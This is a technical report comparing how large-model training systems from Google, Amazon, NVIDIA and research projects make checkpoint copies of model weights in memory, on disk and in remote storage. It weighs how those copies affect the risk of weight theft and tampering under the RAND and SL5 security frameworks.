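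Customers can remove the RAM disks by deleting the service's configuration. Starting a new job on the same machines also triggers a cleanup. The guide describes this cleanup as a way to avoid stale or temporary files, but does not specify whether it removes another job's complete checkpoints.

#### Emergency checkpointing

Google's tools include a simpler method called emergency checkpointing. It uses the same RAM disks for frequent saves, but the training program itself writes to the bucket by copying the state out of the processors again, which pauses training. The Replicator avoids that pause by uploading a checkpoint that is already on the RAM disk.

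According to MaxText, emergency checkpointing saves to the bucket once every 10,000 steps by default, or about every 28 hours at ten seconds per step. This leaves far fewer remote copies than half-hourly backups do, but a job that lost its copies in memory could lose more than a day of training. Users can also turn on a setting that saves an extra checkpoint to the bucket when a machine receives notice that it is about to shut down.

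Google reports that Multi-Tier Checkpointing raised the share of time spent on useful training by 6.59 percent in a job with 35,000 TPU chips. It also reports that thousands of machines can restore a checkpoint in under a minute, while loading one from the bucket used to take up to 30 minutes. Messer and Kakurin do not describe the experiment behind these figures, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from faster recovery and how much from saving more often.

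### Amazon's managed tiered checkpointing

Amazon released its version of multi-tier checkpointing in September 2025 for HyperPod, its service for running large training clusters. The checkpointing system builds on PyTorch's async_save. AWS's *HyperPod managed tiered checkpointing* describes the main component as a memory daemon, a background program that sets aside host memory on each machine and stores checkpoints there.

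HKU SPACE's *Accelerate your model training with managed tiered checkpointing on Amazon SageMaker HyperPod* (2025), a repost of an article by Amazon's engineers, describes the order in which the service makes copies. After staging, the service moves the data into the daemon's memory, sends it to adjacent machines over the network, and periodically writes it to S3. A machine may therefore hold the same shard twice during part of each save, in the training program's staging buffer and in the daemon's memory.

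Amazon does not say how many adjacent machines receive a copy. In its documentation, it promises protection against the failure of one or several machines. This could mean that more than one peer receives a copy, or only that the service can survive several failures if they do not include both machines holding the same shard.

#### How much memory and how often

According to AWS's *Set up managed tiered checkpointing*, customers can give the daemon between 20 and 100 percent of the cluster's memory. AWS's technical reference, *ClusterTieredStorageConfig*, lists a range of 0 to 100 percent. A job could not use the full 100 percent in practice because the training program also needs host memory.

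The lower setting, 20 percent, is 230 GB on the Amazon machine with 1,152 GB of host memory. If the daemon stored each machine's shard and one peer's, a version of the reference job would take 88.6 GB per machine, so two complete versions would fit at 20 percent and six at 50 percent.

The sample program in the setup guide runs for 1,000 steps, saving to memory every 10 steps and to S3 every 50, so 20 of its 100 saves to memory also go to S3. Amazon's advice on the S3 interval varies. The article by its engineers suggests every 100 steps, and AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Checkpointing Library* suggests every 200 for models larger than 10 GB.

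#### The missing retention rule

According to AWS's launch announcement, customers can set how often to save checkpoints and how long to keep them, both in memory and in persistent storage. The library's page likewise describes the memory tier as having "configurable retention policies", but Amazon's documentation does not specify how long a checkpoint stays in memory.

But neither the library nor the cluster configuration, where a customer would expect to find such a setting, has one. The library lists five parameters: the job's name, the number of processes, the S3 location, whether to save to S3, and a logging tool. The cluster configuration has only an on/off switch and the share of memory. None of Amazon's guides gives a default number of versions or a time limit.

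The daemon has limited memory, so it eventually has to delete or overwrite something. It could keep only the latest version or keep adding versions until its memory is full. For the reference job, with half of each machine's memory allocated, the second policy would keep six versions.

It is also unclear what happens to the checkpoints when a job ends. Turning the feature off removes the daemon from the cluster, which should release its memory. The only cleanup step in the engineers' article is uninstalling the Python library. That library runs with the training program, so uninstalling it would not necessarily stop the daemon or clear its checkpoints.

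#### Old checkpoints in S3

The standard sample never deletes anything from S3, so all 20 checkpoints are still there after 1,000 steps. Amazon recommends setting retention policies to control storage costs but leaves the choice to the customer.

Customers who use Ray, an open-source system for running programs across many machines, can let it manage the S3 copies. The example in AWS's *Tiered checkpointing* configures Ray to keep three checkpoints and turns off a setting that normally deletes a local checkpoint after the upload. Here the "local" checkpoint is the one in S3, so Ray would delete the copy it was supposed to keep if the setting were on.

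This example writes every checkpoint to S3, while the standard sample writes one in five. It uploads more data but leaves fewer copies, because Ray removes the older ones. Amazon does not mention any effect of this limit on the copies in memory.

Amazon reports that it tested the service on clusters with hundreds to more than 15,000 GPUs and that saves took seconds. It has not reported which models it used, how often it saved or how saving affected training speed, so readers cannot compare the service's performance with TierCheck's or Google's.

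### Counting rules

Four quantities determine the counts:

- *d* is the number of slices or replicas that each save a complete set.
- *p* is the number of peers that hold a copy of each machine's shard.
- *h* is the number of finished versions that Amazon's daemon keeps in memory.
- *n* is the number of checkpoints in remote storage that nobody has deleted.

| System | Complete sets in host memory between saves | Extra sets in host memory during a save | Complete sets in remote storage |
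| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TierCheck | 2 bases | 1 or 2 bases | 1 base, or 2 while old and new overlap |
| Google Multi-Tier, TPUs | *d* | up to *d* | *n* |
| Google Multi-Tier, GPUs | 1 + *p* | at least 1 + *p*, and more if an older version is still uploading | *n* |
| Google emergency checkpointing | *d* | up to *d* | *n* |
| Amazon HyperPod | *h* × (1 + *p*) | 1 + *p*, and a staged set | *n* |

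The Google rows are based on the assumption that TPU slices save identical data and that GPU replicas divide one set among themselves. TierCheck's row is based on the assumption that TierCheck deletes old remote bases, as the storage test suggests. If it doesn't, the last entry in that row is also *n*. TierCheck's machines may also hold only one complete base until the peer copy arrives.

TierCheck's differentials count separately as partial copies. Each tier holds one chain of differentials, which grows until the next base commits. In the storage test, a chain reached half the size of a base. At the same ratio and 12 bytes per parameter, each machine in the reference job would hold 114 GB just before a new base and 152 GB while the two bases overlap. The comparable figure for Gemini is 177 GB.

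The retention times follow from the deletion rules:

| System | How long a version stays in host memory | How long it stays in remote storage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TierCheck | Until the next base commits, so at least 50 steps by default | Apparently until the next base commits |
| Google Multi-Tier | Until every machine has saved a newer version and any upload has finished | Until the customer deletes it |
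| Google emergency checkpointing | Not documented | Until the customer deletes it |
| Amazon HyperPod | Not documented | Until the customer, or a tool such as Ray, deletes it |

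## How many copies does each design leave, where, and for how long?

For the same reference job, Gemini keeps two complete copies of the training state in host memory between saves, and a Google TPU setup keeps eight. A storage system that never deletes anything holds 2,592 copies by the end of a 54-day run.

The table below assumes a 54-day run at ten seconds per step. For designs that don't specify a backup interval, it assumes the job saves to remote storage every 30 minutes, which *FFTrainer* calls typical, citing ByteDance and Meta. Remote copies stay until someone deletes them, except in TierCheck, which apparently deletes its own.

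A set is a full training state unless otherwise noted in the cell. In each cell with a plus sign, the first number counts committed sets. The second is the maximum number of sets that the job may still be writing, or that may remain in a buffer after the job no longer needs them. A question mark means the developers do not state the number, so it comes from a test result, a sample program or the way the design works. The GPU column counts the working weights, with 16-bit sets before the slash and 32-bit sets after it.

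| Design | GPU memory | Host memory | Local disk | Remote storage after 54 days | Largest saved share on one machine | Retention time in memory or on local disk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PyTorch DCP, default async_save | 8 / 1 | 16-bit: 0 + 8?; 32-bit: 0 + 1 | 0 | 2,592 + 1 | 1/16 of the 16-bit weights? | Until the upload finishes |
| DataStates-LLM, 80 GB buffer per machine | 8 / 1 | 0 + 1.8? | 0 | 2,592 + 1 | 1/128 | Until later saves overwrite it |
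| Gemini, two copies | 8 / 1 | 2 + 2 | 0 | 432 + 1 | 1/64 | Two save intervals? |
| REFT | 8 / 1 | 16-bit: 1.1 + 1.1; 32-bit: 2 + 2 | 0 | Set by the user | 1/64 | Until a later save overwrites it |
| FFTrainer | 8 / 1 | 32-bit only: 2 + 0, or 2 + 2? | 0 | 933 + 1 | 1/64 of the 32-bit weights? | One or two steps |
| PHOENIX, one peer | 8 / 1 | 16-bit: 8 + 8; 32-bit: 2 + 2? | 0 | Set by the user | 1/16 of the 16-bit weights | About two steps |
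| Checkmate | 8 / 8 | 1 on shadow nodes | 0 | Set by the user | 1/128 | One step |
| Amazon checkpointless | 8 / 2 | 0? | 0 | Set by the user | 1/64 of the 32-bit weights, in GPU memory | While the job runs |
| NVIDIA local, two copies on SSDs | 8 / 1 | Temporary staging | 2 + 2 | 2,592 + 1 | 1/64 | Until a later save succeeds |
| FastPersist | 8 / 1 | Small buffers | 1 per save, + 1 | Set by the user | 1/128 of each version | Until someone deletes it |
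| ByteCheckpoint | 8 / 1 | 0 + 3? | 0 | 2,592 + 1 | 1/128 | Until the software overwrites or deletes it |
| TierCheck | 8 / 1 | 2 + 2 | 0 | 1 + 1? | 1/64 | Until the next base commits |
| Google Multi-Tier, GPUs, one peer | 8 / 1 | 2 + 4? | 0 | 2,592 + 1 | 1/64 | Until every machine has a newer version and uploads finish |
| Google Multi-Tier, TPUs | 0 / 8? | 8 + 8 | 0 | 2,592 + 1 | 1/16 | Same as on GPUs |
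| Google emergency, TPUs | 0 / 8? | 8 + 8? | 0 | 46 + 1 | 1/16 | Not documented |
| Amazon tiered | 8 / 1 | 2 + 2, or up to 12 in all? | 0 | 9,331 + 1? | 1/64? | Not documented |

"Set by the user" does not mean zero. The survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) points out that copies in memory may not last as long as copies in ordinary storage, and recommends using both. Leto has no row because it adds only parity data and relies on another system for its checkpoints.

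Amazon's figure of 9,331 is the least certain of the remote figures. It comes from sample code that writes to S3 every 50 steps, and a customer training a model this large would probably choose a longer interval. At the intervals of 100 and 200 steps that Amazon suggests elsewhere, the totals are 4,665 and 2,332.

DataStates-LLM can also write its copies to each machine's own NVMe drives instead of a shared file system. With half-hourly saves and no deletion, the reference job would then fill 10 TB of disk on each machine in less than five days.

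Saving checkpoints makes the weights readable in more places and for longer. In most of these designs, though, no machine ends up with a larger share of the 16-bit weights than the sixteenth its GPUs already hold during training.

### Three rows worked out

Gemini's row starts from the 44.3 GB shard that each machine saves. With two copies, each machine also holds its partner's:

44.3 GB × 2 = 88.6 GB of committed checkpoint per machine

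The second buffer doubles this to 177 GB, or 22.7 TB across all the machines. That is four complete sets, of which two are committed.

For Google's service on GPUs, the sizing rule gives the space the service reserves:

44.3 GB × 6.6 = 292 GB per machine

The whole cluster reserves 37.4 TB, more than enough for six complete sets. Between saves, only 88.6 GB per machine has to contain a committed checkpoint, the same amount as with Gemini, so counting copies from the size of the RAM disks would give three times the usual number. The 292 GB reserved on each machine is a large share of host memory on some hardware. It would take up 46 percent of the 640 GB on a Google machine with eight A100 GPUs listed in the Gemini paper.

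The remote storage figure depends only on the calendar and the size of a checkpoint:

54 days × 48 backups per day = 2,592 complete sets

2,592 × 5.67 TB = 14.7 PB

These checkpoints hold 5,184 sets of weights from different training steps. A leak of all of them would reveal how the model developed, but many would be early versions that work much worse than the final one.

### Complete copies that are not committed

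The number after the plus sign can include a complete set. For example, NVIDIA's *Checkpointing in NeMo AutoModel*, a guide to another of its training libraries, explains that the library publishes a finished background save only when the next save begins or the job shuts down cleanly. If the job crashes before then, the checkpoint stays marked as in progress even if every file is complete, and the job restarts from the previous one.

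With half-hourly backups, a checkpoint that took one minute to write would thus count as in progress for another 29 minutes. It could not be used for recovery during that time, even though it is a complete copy of the weights and may remain after a crash.

A storage location can also hold all the weights but not everything a job needs to resume exactly. When the same library writes to an object store, the weights and optimizer data go to the bucket, but the random seeds, the position in the training data and the pointer to the latest checkpoint stay on the training machines. The table still counts the bucket's copy as a complete set, because the missing items are tiny and contain no weights.

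### Set-hours

In this report, a set-hour is one complete set kept for one hour. One set kept for a day is 24 set-hours, and so are 24 sets kept for an hour each. Set-hours distinguish a copy that lasts ten seconds from one that lasts a year, while a simple count of sets does not.

In memory, the number of committed sets stays constant while the versions change. If *c* is that number and *T* is the length of the run in hours, then

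set-hours in memory = *c* × *T*

In remote storage, the number grows with every backup. If nobody deletes anything, the first backup stays for nearly the whole run and the last for almost no time, so the average is half the run. With Δ hours between backups, the total is approximately

set-hours in remote storage = (*T* / Δ) × (*T* / 2) = *T*² / (2Δ)

The reference run lasts 1,296 hours:

| Where the sets are | Sets | Set-hours during the run |
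| --- | --- | --- |
| Staging buffer released after each half-hourly save | 1, for 126 seconds at a time | 91 |
| Gemini's host memory, committed sets only | 2 | 2,592 |
| Gemini's host memory, both buffers | 4 | 5,184 |
| Google's TPU RAM disks, committed sets only | 8 | 10,368 |
| Remote storage, Google's emergency default | 46 at the end | 30,000 |
| Remote storage, every three hours | 432 at the end | 280,000 |
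| Remote storage, every half hour | 2,592 at the end | 1.68 million |

The 126 seconds come from PyTorch and Google's Llama 3 405B test, which used fewer GPUs than the reference job. The first row counts one staged set. If all eight replicas staged their 16-bit weights, those weights would take up eight times as many set-hours.

Half-hourly backups produce 648 times as many set-hours as Gemini's two committed sets. The ratio grows with the length of the run, because doubling *T* doubles the set-hours in memory but quadruples those in remote storage. The difference is small for runs of a few hours, and after two hours the formula gives 4 set-hours for both.

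The gap widens further after training ends. If the operator clears the memory, the total for memory stops growing, but the 2,592 stored checkpoints add 2,592 set-hours every hour, as many as Gemini's two committed sets accumulate during the entire run. Keeping the stored checkpoints for one more year adds 22.7 million set-hours.

Crashes barely change the comparison. Wang and colleagues cite the training of OPT-175B, which used 992 GPUs and failed about 110 times in two months. At that rate, the reference job would fail about 100 times in 54 days. Gemini writes up to two extra sets to memory after each failure. If each set lasted 12 minutes, the time a recovery took in Gemini's tests, the extra sets would add up to about 40 set-hours.

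The main weakness of set-hours is that they count all sets equally, even though the copies in memory always contain the newest weights and most of the stored ones are old. Someone who cares only about the finished model could count only the last few days of backups. Even then, the backups from the last three days would total 144 sets and about 5,200 set-hours by the end of the run, while Gemini's committed sets would add 144 set-hours in those three days.

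### Changing one assumption at a time

Keeping a third copy in memory raises Gemini's committed data from 88.6 to 133 GB per machine, or 266 GB with both buffers. The committed sets then amount to 3,888 set-hours, still less than 0.25% of the remote total.

According to *PHOENIX*, one peer copy is enough for the vast majority of jobs if the copies are in different racks, and a second adds safety where racks fail often. If *q* is the chance that a given rack fails during one step, the chance of losing every copy of a shard in that step is *q*² with one peer and *q*³ with two. For a *q* of one in 10,000, those chances are one in 100 million and one in a trillion. Google Cloud's example configuration lists two peers for each machine, though its sizing rule for GPUs covers only one. A reference job with two peers would keep three committed sets in memory.

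The number of copies in Google's TPU design and the number of 16-bit sets in PHOENIX both grow with the number of data-parallel replicas, so they would double with 16 replicas instead of eight. Gemini keeps the same number of copies however many replicas train the model.

Some jobs deliberately keep a full copy of the training state in every replica. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a job that does this across 10 to 20 replicas, so that one failure removes little of the training capacity. To make room, the system moves optimizer data to host memory, and the GPUs fetch it when needed. Fetching 1 GB takes about 60 milliseconds.

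In the reference job, this design would keep eight full states at all times, even before any checkpoint was saved. Each GPU would have to fetch 38 GB of optimizer data, which would take 2.3 seconds if the transfer didn't overlap with other work. If the system moves the 32-bit master weights along with the moments, the host memory of the 128 machines would contain eight sets of them. These sets would be working data, not checkpoints, so a list of checkpoint files would not include them.

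Even 20 full states kept in memory throughout the run come to 25,920 set-hours, or 1.5 percent of the total for half-hourly backups to a remote archive that nobody prunes. No plausible number of in-memory replicas would come close to the archive's total.

**Changes to the remote backups.** Each row below changes one thing about the half-hourly archive:

| Remote backups | Sets after 54 days | Space before redundancy | Set-hours during the run |
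| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every 30 minutes, nothing deleted | 2,592 | 14.7 PB | 1.68 million |
| Every 5 minutes | 15,552 | 88 PB | 10.1 million |
| Every 3 hours | 432 | 2.4 PB | 280,000 |
| Keep only the latest three | 3 | 17 TB | 3,900 |
| Google's example deletion schedule | up to 41 | up to 232 TB | up to 53,000 |
| Save only the 16-bit weights | 2,592 | 2.1 PB | 1.68 million |

The total storage is inversely proportional to the backup interval. Wang and colleagues write that developers commonly saved as rarely as every three hours to limit storage, which takes a sixth of the space that half-hourly backups need. The five-minute row uses the rate at which DeepSeek's cluster saved checkpoints. At that rate, the checkpoints for one model would total 88 PB. Probably no one would keep that much, so some deletion is practically unavoidable.

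Limiting the number of backups has a much larger effect. Keeping only the latest three, as AWS's example for Ray does, brings remote storage into the same range as memory, at about one and a half times the set-hours of Gemini's committed copies. The interval then hardly affects the count, because a job that saves more often also deletes more often.

Han and colleagues measured a similar effect in TierCheck's storage test. By step 100, a comparison method that deleted nothing had stored 1,140 GiB, five times the 228 GiB that TierCheck's remote storage fell back to after each deletion. The gap would keep growing with the length of the run.

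If a run keeps only the latest three half-hourly backups, the oldest is at most an hour and a half old. If a fault damages the model and nobody notices for two hours, no good checkpoint remains. Google's example schedule avoids this by keeping hourly, daily, weekly and monthly backups. It leaves at most 41 in a 54-day run, and probably fewer, since one backup can serve as both the hourly and the daily copy. Even 41 would be less than 2 percent of the full archive.

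Saving only the weights has the opposite effect, removing six sevenths of the data but none of the 2,592 checkpoints. The number of weight sets halves, from 5,184 to 2,592, because the 32-bit copies are gone, but each remaining set is enough to run the model. If the software gathers the weights into one file, the largest share of the model stored in one place also rises from a 128th to the whole. The job would still need at least one recent full state to resume exactly. If it kept three full states and a weights-only archive of the whole run, it would use 2.1 PB in total. Storage costs would then look well controlled, even though the number of usable models would be almost as high as before.

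### What the table leaves out

The remote column counts each checkpoint once, but storage systems keep redundant data. The 14.7 PB take up 44 PB of disk if every block is stored three times, as in ordinary HDFS, or 22 PB with HDFS's default erasure coding. Amazon and Google customers cannot calculate the disk space used from the number of objects in a bucket.

Even with a limit of three checkpoints, a bucket with versioning turned on may still hold all 2,592, although a normal listing shows only three.

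Copies that other jobs make are a larger omission. At ByteDance's average rate, evaluations would leave up to 1,020 weights-only sets if nobody deleted them. By the end of the run, these would total about 660,000 set-hours, more than sixty times the figure for Google's TPU RAM disks.

Later training adds its own checkpoints. Over six months, Wan and colleagues counted 68,621 post-training jobs that used Megatron on ByteDance's platform, about five times the 13,727 pre-training jobs. Post-training includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Many of these jobs were probably small or short, and several may have started from the same model. Still, each job that loads a checkpoint puts a set of weights on another group of machines, and copies of any new checkpoints it saves are counted separately.

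The table also leaves out data on the drives of faulty machines. With two local copies on SSDs, the 15 to 96 machines that might leave during the run would hold between 0.2 and 1.5 sets' worth of data in total. These pieces fit neither the committed nor the in-progress column, and a count of the running cluster would not include them.

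## Does every extra copy make the weights easier to steal?

Half-hourly backups of the reference job add up to 648 times as many set-hours as Gemini's committed copies, but that does not make them 648 times as likely to leak. On one view, every copy adds risk because somebody has to protect it. On the other, a copy adds risk mainly when it gives a new machine, program or account access to the weights.

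The two views differ on whether copies can leak independently. Suppose each storage system has a 1 percent chance of leaking in a year. If a developer keeps ten copies in ten unrelated systems, the chance that at least one leaks is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 percent. If all ten are in one system under the same permissions, the chance stays at about 1 percent, because any fault that exposes one copy exposes all ten.

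### RAND's case for fewer copies

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) makes the best case for the first view. RAND interviewed 32 experts and defined five security levels, from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

Limits on copies first appear at SL2, which should stop most professional attackers looking for easy targets. At this level, a developer gathers all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems with access controls. RAND considers this a prerequisite for many other protections. The weights also have to stay on servers and not become "an arbitrary file on an arbitrary file system".

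A developer can protect the main copy well and still lose the weights through a less secure copy. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists such copies as a separate way around the main defenses. Checkpointing can easily create them, for example on an evaluation cluster or on the disks of a machine sent for repair.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) adapts RAND's framework to research methods, which are harder to contain than weights because they are not a single digital object. Checkpointing makes weights a little more like research methods in this respect, because it scatters pieces of them over many machines.

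But RAND's SL2 recommendation limits the number of systems that hold copies, not the number of copies. A thousand checkpoints in one well-guarded store could meet it, while three copies on three neglected file servers would not. In practice, the recommendation is close to the second view.

The experts disagreed more about how many people should have access to the weights than about the number of copies. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens. Others thought such a cut was unnecessary or unworkable.

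### Newer guidance limits places

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) turns RAND's highest security level into draft requirements. Every system that directly uses the weights must be inside a Weight Enclave, an isolated network within a single facility. Only tested and signed code may run there, and hardware limits how fast data can leave. Larger transfers must move on encrypted physical media.

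An outbound bandwidth limit low enough to protect the weights would rule out ordinary remote checkpoints. Half-hourly backups of the reference job need an average of 3.15 GB per second, and at that speed a set of 16-bit weights could leave the enclave in about four minutes. For the weights to take a year to leave, the limit would have to be about 26 KB per second, and one full checkpoint would then take seven years. Any limit high enough for the checkpoints would also let the weights out within minutes, so the checkpoint storage has to be inside the enclave.

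An ordinary S3 bucket could not meet the single-facility rule because it stores data across several zones. With all the storage in one facility, a fire could destroy every copy. The operator could carry encrypted drives to another site once a day, but a disaster might then erase a day of training, compared with about half an hour with remote backups.

RAND's experts already disagreed about such limits in 2024. Some considered them extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. Thiergart and colleagues rely on them if every other safeguard fails, but list training across several sites as an unsolved problem.

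*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, also organizes security by zone. Its storage zone includes both local disks and object stores. It recommends checkpointing to keep jobs running through failures, and calls for operators to set security requirements for intermediate data as well as finished models.

According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, common standards don't define weights and checkpoints as critical data. A company could therefore comply with one of these standards and still treat its checkpoint bucket like any other backup.

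### What each tier adds

The table compares the copies with the working weights in GPU memory, assuming the operator has added no protection beyond the usual settings.

| Copy | New access it creates | After power-off | Encryption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own host memory | Little, unless the GPUs shut the host out | Lost | Usually none |
| Peer's host memory | A network service on each machine | Lost | Depends on the training network |
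| Local SSD | Anyone who obtains the drive, and possibly other accounts on the machine | Stays | Only if the operator turns it on |
| Remote storage | Every account with permission to read the bucket or directory | Stays | Common in cloud storage, often with keys the provider manages |
| Evaluation cluster | Another cluster's machines, software and staff | Stays if stored on disk | Depends on that cluster |

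**Memory.** The GPUs on each machine of the reference job already hold a sixteenth of the 16-bit weights. On an ordinary machine, someone with full control of the operating system can usually read GPU memory as well as main memory, so a staged copy exposes the weights to few new people. A peer copy raises each machine's share of the 32-bit weights from a 128th to a 64th, but the smallest group of machines holding a complete set of weights is still the 16 machines of one replica.

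The software that makes the copies can matter more. Amazon's tiered service opens nine network ports on every machine, or 1,152 in the reference job, according to AWS's *Security considerations for managed tiered checkpointing*. Amazon's default settings restrict access to these ports, and AWS recommends keeping the restrictions.

Peer copies also cross the network. At SL2, RAND does not allow unencrypted weights to be sent over an unencrypted channel. Read literally, this rule also covers the weights that GPUs exchange during ordinary training with ZeRO. Thiergart and colleagues require encryption on all connections between accelerators in an enclave. That would protect the training traffic, but not necessarily a copy sent from one machine's host memory to another's.

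Guo and Tomlinson warn that if nobody properly clears GPU memory after a task, the next customer may be able to read what remains. The same precaution makes sense for host memory. Overwriting Gemini's 177 GB of buffers at 50 GB per second would take less than four seconds. Doing so when the job ends or a machine leaves does not slow recovery, but doing it after every crash would destroy the copies that make recovery fast.

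**Local disks.** A checkpoint stored on a local SSD can leave the building when the drive does. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* recommends encrypting stored data, tracking who holds decommissioned hardware, and destroying that hardware securely. The operator also needs a rule for drives that are not yet due for destruction, such as those in machines that are sent out for repair and may come back.

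A remote storage bucket gives much more access to the weights than the other tiers do, because it collects all the shards in one place. According to Google Cloud, customers must give its checkpointing service the Storage Object User role on the bucket, which lets the service read, write and delete files. The service runs on every training machine, so a machine that holds only a 64th of a checkpoint in memory also runs a program with permission to read all 2,592 checkpoints in the archive.

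The account name in Google's sample command includes the customer's project but not the cluster, so another cluster in the same project that runs the service could apparently use the same permission. A separate project for each sensitive model would be safer. Google also describes an optional step that lets the project's default machine account read the bucket. Customers who don't need it can skip it, so that fewer accounts can read the bucket.

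### A bucket can also endanger the cluster

Someone who can write to the bucket may be able to do more damage than someone who can only read it. Amazon's tiered service loads checkpoints from S3 with pickle, Python's standard format for saving objects. Loading a pickle file can run code inside it, so a person who altered a checkpoint could run their own code on the training machines. AWS therefore warns that the bucket becomes part of the cluster's "trust boundary", meaning that the cluster's security depends on the bucket's.

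AWS recommends giving access only to the users and roles that the training cluster needs, setting policies that block unauthorized changes, and logging how the S3 bucket is used. It also tells customers to choose bucket names carefully to keep others from taking over the bucket. Its guide lists S3 encryption as a topic but doesn't recommend any settings for it.

The problem extends beyond Amazon. TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance* reports that government agencies also list attacks through saved model files among the risks to AI models. Formats that store only numbers, such as safetensors, avoid running code when a program loads the weights. A job can also check a file's digital signature before opening it, provided that people with access to the bucket cannot reach the signing key.

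The number of checkpoints hardly affects the risk of tampering, since one altered file is enough if the job loads it. Deleting old checkpoints also does little to protect the newest weights from theft. If the reference job cuts its archive from 2,592 checkpoints to three, an account that can read the bucket can still read the latest version of the model.

Deletion does help in other ways. It hides how the model developed and leaves less data behind after the run, when fewer people may be watching the bucket. The developer could also move older checkpoints to a second bucket that the training machines cannot read. Recovery from an ordinary crash would be just as fast, but going back to last week's weights would take longer because someone would first have to grant access.

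Protecting checkpoints from tampering can make them harder to delete. RAND recommends backup storage in which nobody can change the stored files. If this storage also prevents deletion until a set date, the developer can't remove an unwanted checkpoint before then. A short lock on the newest few checkpoints would be a reasonable compromise.

### Who holds the keys

Encryption protects weights on a stolen drive, but it doesn't protect weights in a storage bucket from an account that has permission to both read the files and use the key. For stored weights, RAND recommends 256-bit encryption from SL2 upward, with the keys in a separate management system. The developer then has to control both who can read the file and who can use the key.

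Encryption itself should add little to the recovery time. If a machine could decrypt 10 GB per second, its 44.3 GB shard would take 4.4 seconds. That is longer than the 0.9 seconds for fetching the shard from a peer, but short compared with the 7 to 12 minutes Gemini took for a whole recovery. Many encryption methods also detect changes to the file as they decrypt it.

The location of the key has a larger effect. For a local SSD, there are two main choices:

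- **Only in the machine's memory.** The key disappears when the power goes off, so a removed drive is unreadable. But the job can't use the files after a power cut either, and the SSD loses its main advantage over a RAM disk.
- **On a key server.** The job can read the files again after a power cut. However, recovery now depends on the key server, which has to be running and able to recognize the machine.

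At SL5, RAND recommends having no alternative way to recover a lost key. This removes one way an attacker might get the weights, but a developer who loses the key also loses every checkpoint encrypted with it.

Encryption can interfere with checkpointing features that depend on the contents of files. If each machine encrypted its files with a different key, identical replicas would no longer have matching files, and Google's Replicator would have to compare the files before encryption or make the copies it now avoids. A job that restarts on a different number of GPUs also needs the keys to every piece it loads, including pieces that other machines saved.

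### What confidential computing covers

Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and on the network, but a processor has to decrypt the data to use it. Confidential computing protects the data during use by processing it inside a hardware-protected area, which Guo and Tomlinson describe as isolated from the operating system and even from the data center's operators.

RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing should be the next major step in protecting weights, although the technology was not ready for production in mid-2024. Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in 2026. On NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, memory isolation and code checks depend on a protected area in the CPU rather than on the GPU itself. Commercial products are not designed to stop physical attacks, and current systems cannot prevent someone from leaking data by combining permitted operations.

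A staged copy of a checkpoint stays protected while it remains in protected memory. Once the software writes it to an unprotected RAM disk, a local drive or a bucket, the copy needs its own encryption.

If the GPUs block the host from reading their memory, an unencrypted copy in ordinary host memory gives the host's software and administrators access to the weights that they would not otherwise have. That makes the copy a serious weakness, even though it never leaves the machine.

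Thiergart and colleagues propose that the accelerator encrypt all data before the host can read it, using keys the host cannot reach. Host memory, peers, disks and remote storage would then hold only encrypted shards, and an extra copy in any of them would reveal little without the keys. After a machine failure, the replacement's GPUs would have to prove that they are genuine and run approved software before receiving the keys. This adds a step to recovery, and the keys must be kept somewhere other than on the failed GPU.

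### Extra copies in memory can help protect the archive

Thiergart and colleagues also require two people to approve critical operations on protected weights. If every recovery needed this approval and each approval took half an hour, the reference job's 26 to 164 interruptions would add 13 to 82 hours of waiting, or about 1 to 6 percent of the run.

Copies in memory avoid most of this delay. If the job recovers automatically from host memory or a peer in 19 cases out of 20, and needs approval only to read the remote archive, the total wait falls to between 40 minutes and about four hours. The developer can then keep strict controls on the archive without delaying most recoveries. A rule that minimized the number of copies might remove the memory tiers and force the job to read from the archive after every crash.

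Evaluations would still need access about six times a day at ByteDance's rate, though training does not have to wait for them. Thiergart and colleagues would keep any system that needs direct access to the weights inside an enclave. A developer without an enclave could send each evaluation cluster only the 16-bit weights it needs, give it no read access to the archive, and delete the weights after the test. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes stronger protection for finished models, including one-way data connections. But its design requires fixed software and limited connectivity, which would be awkward for a team that changes its tests every week.
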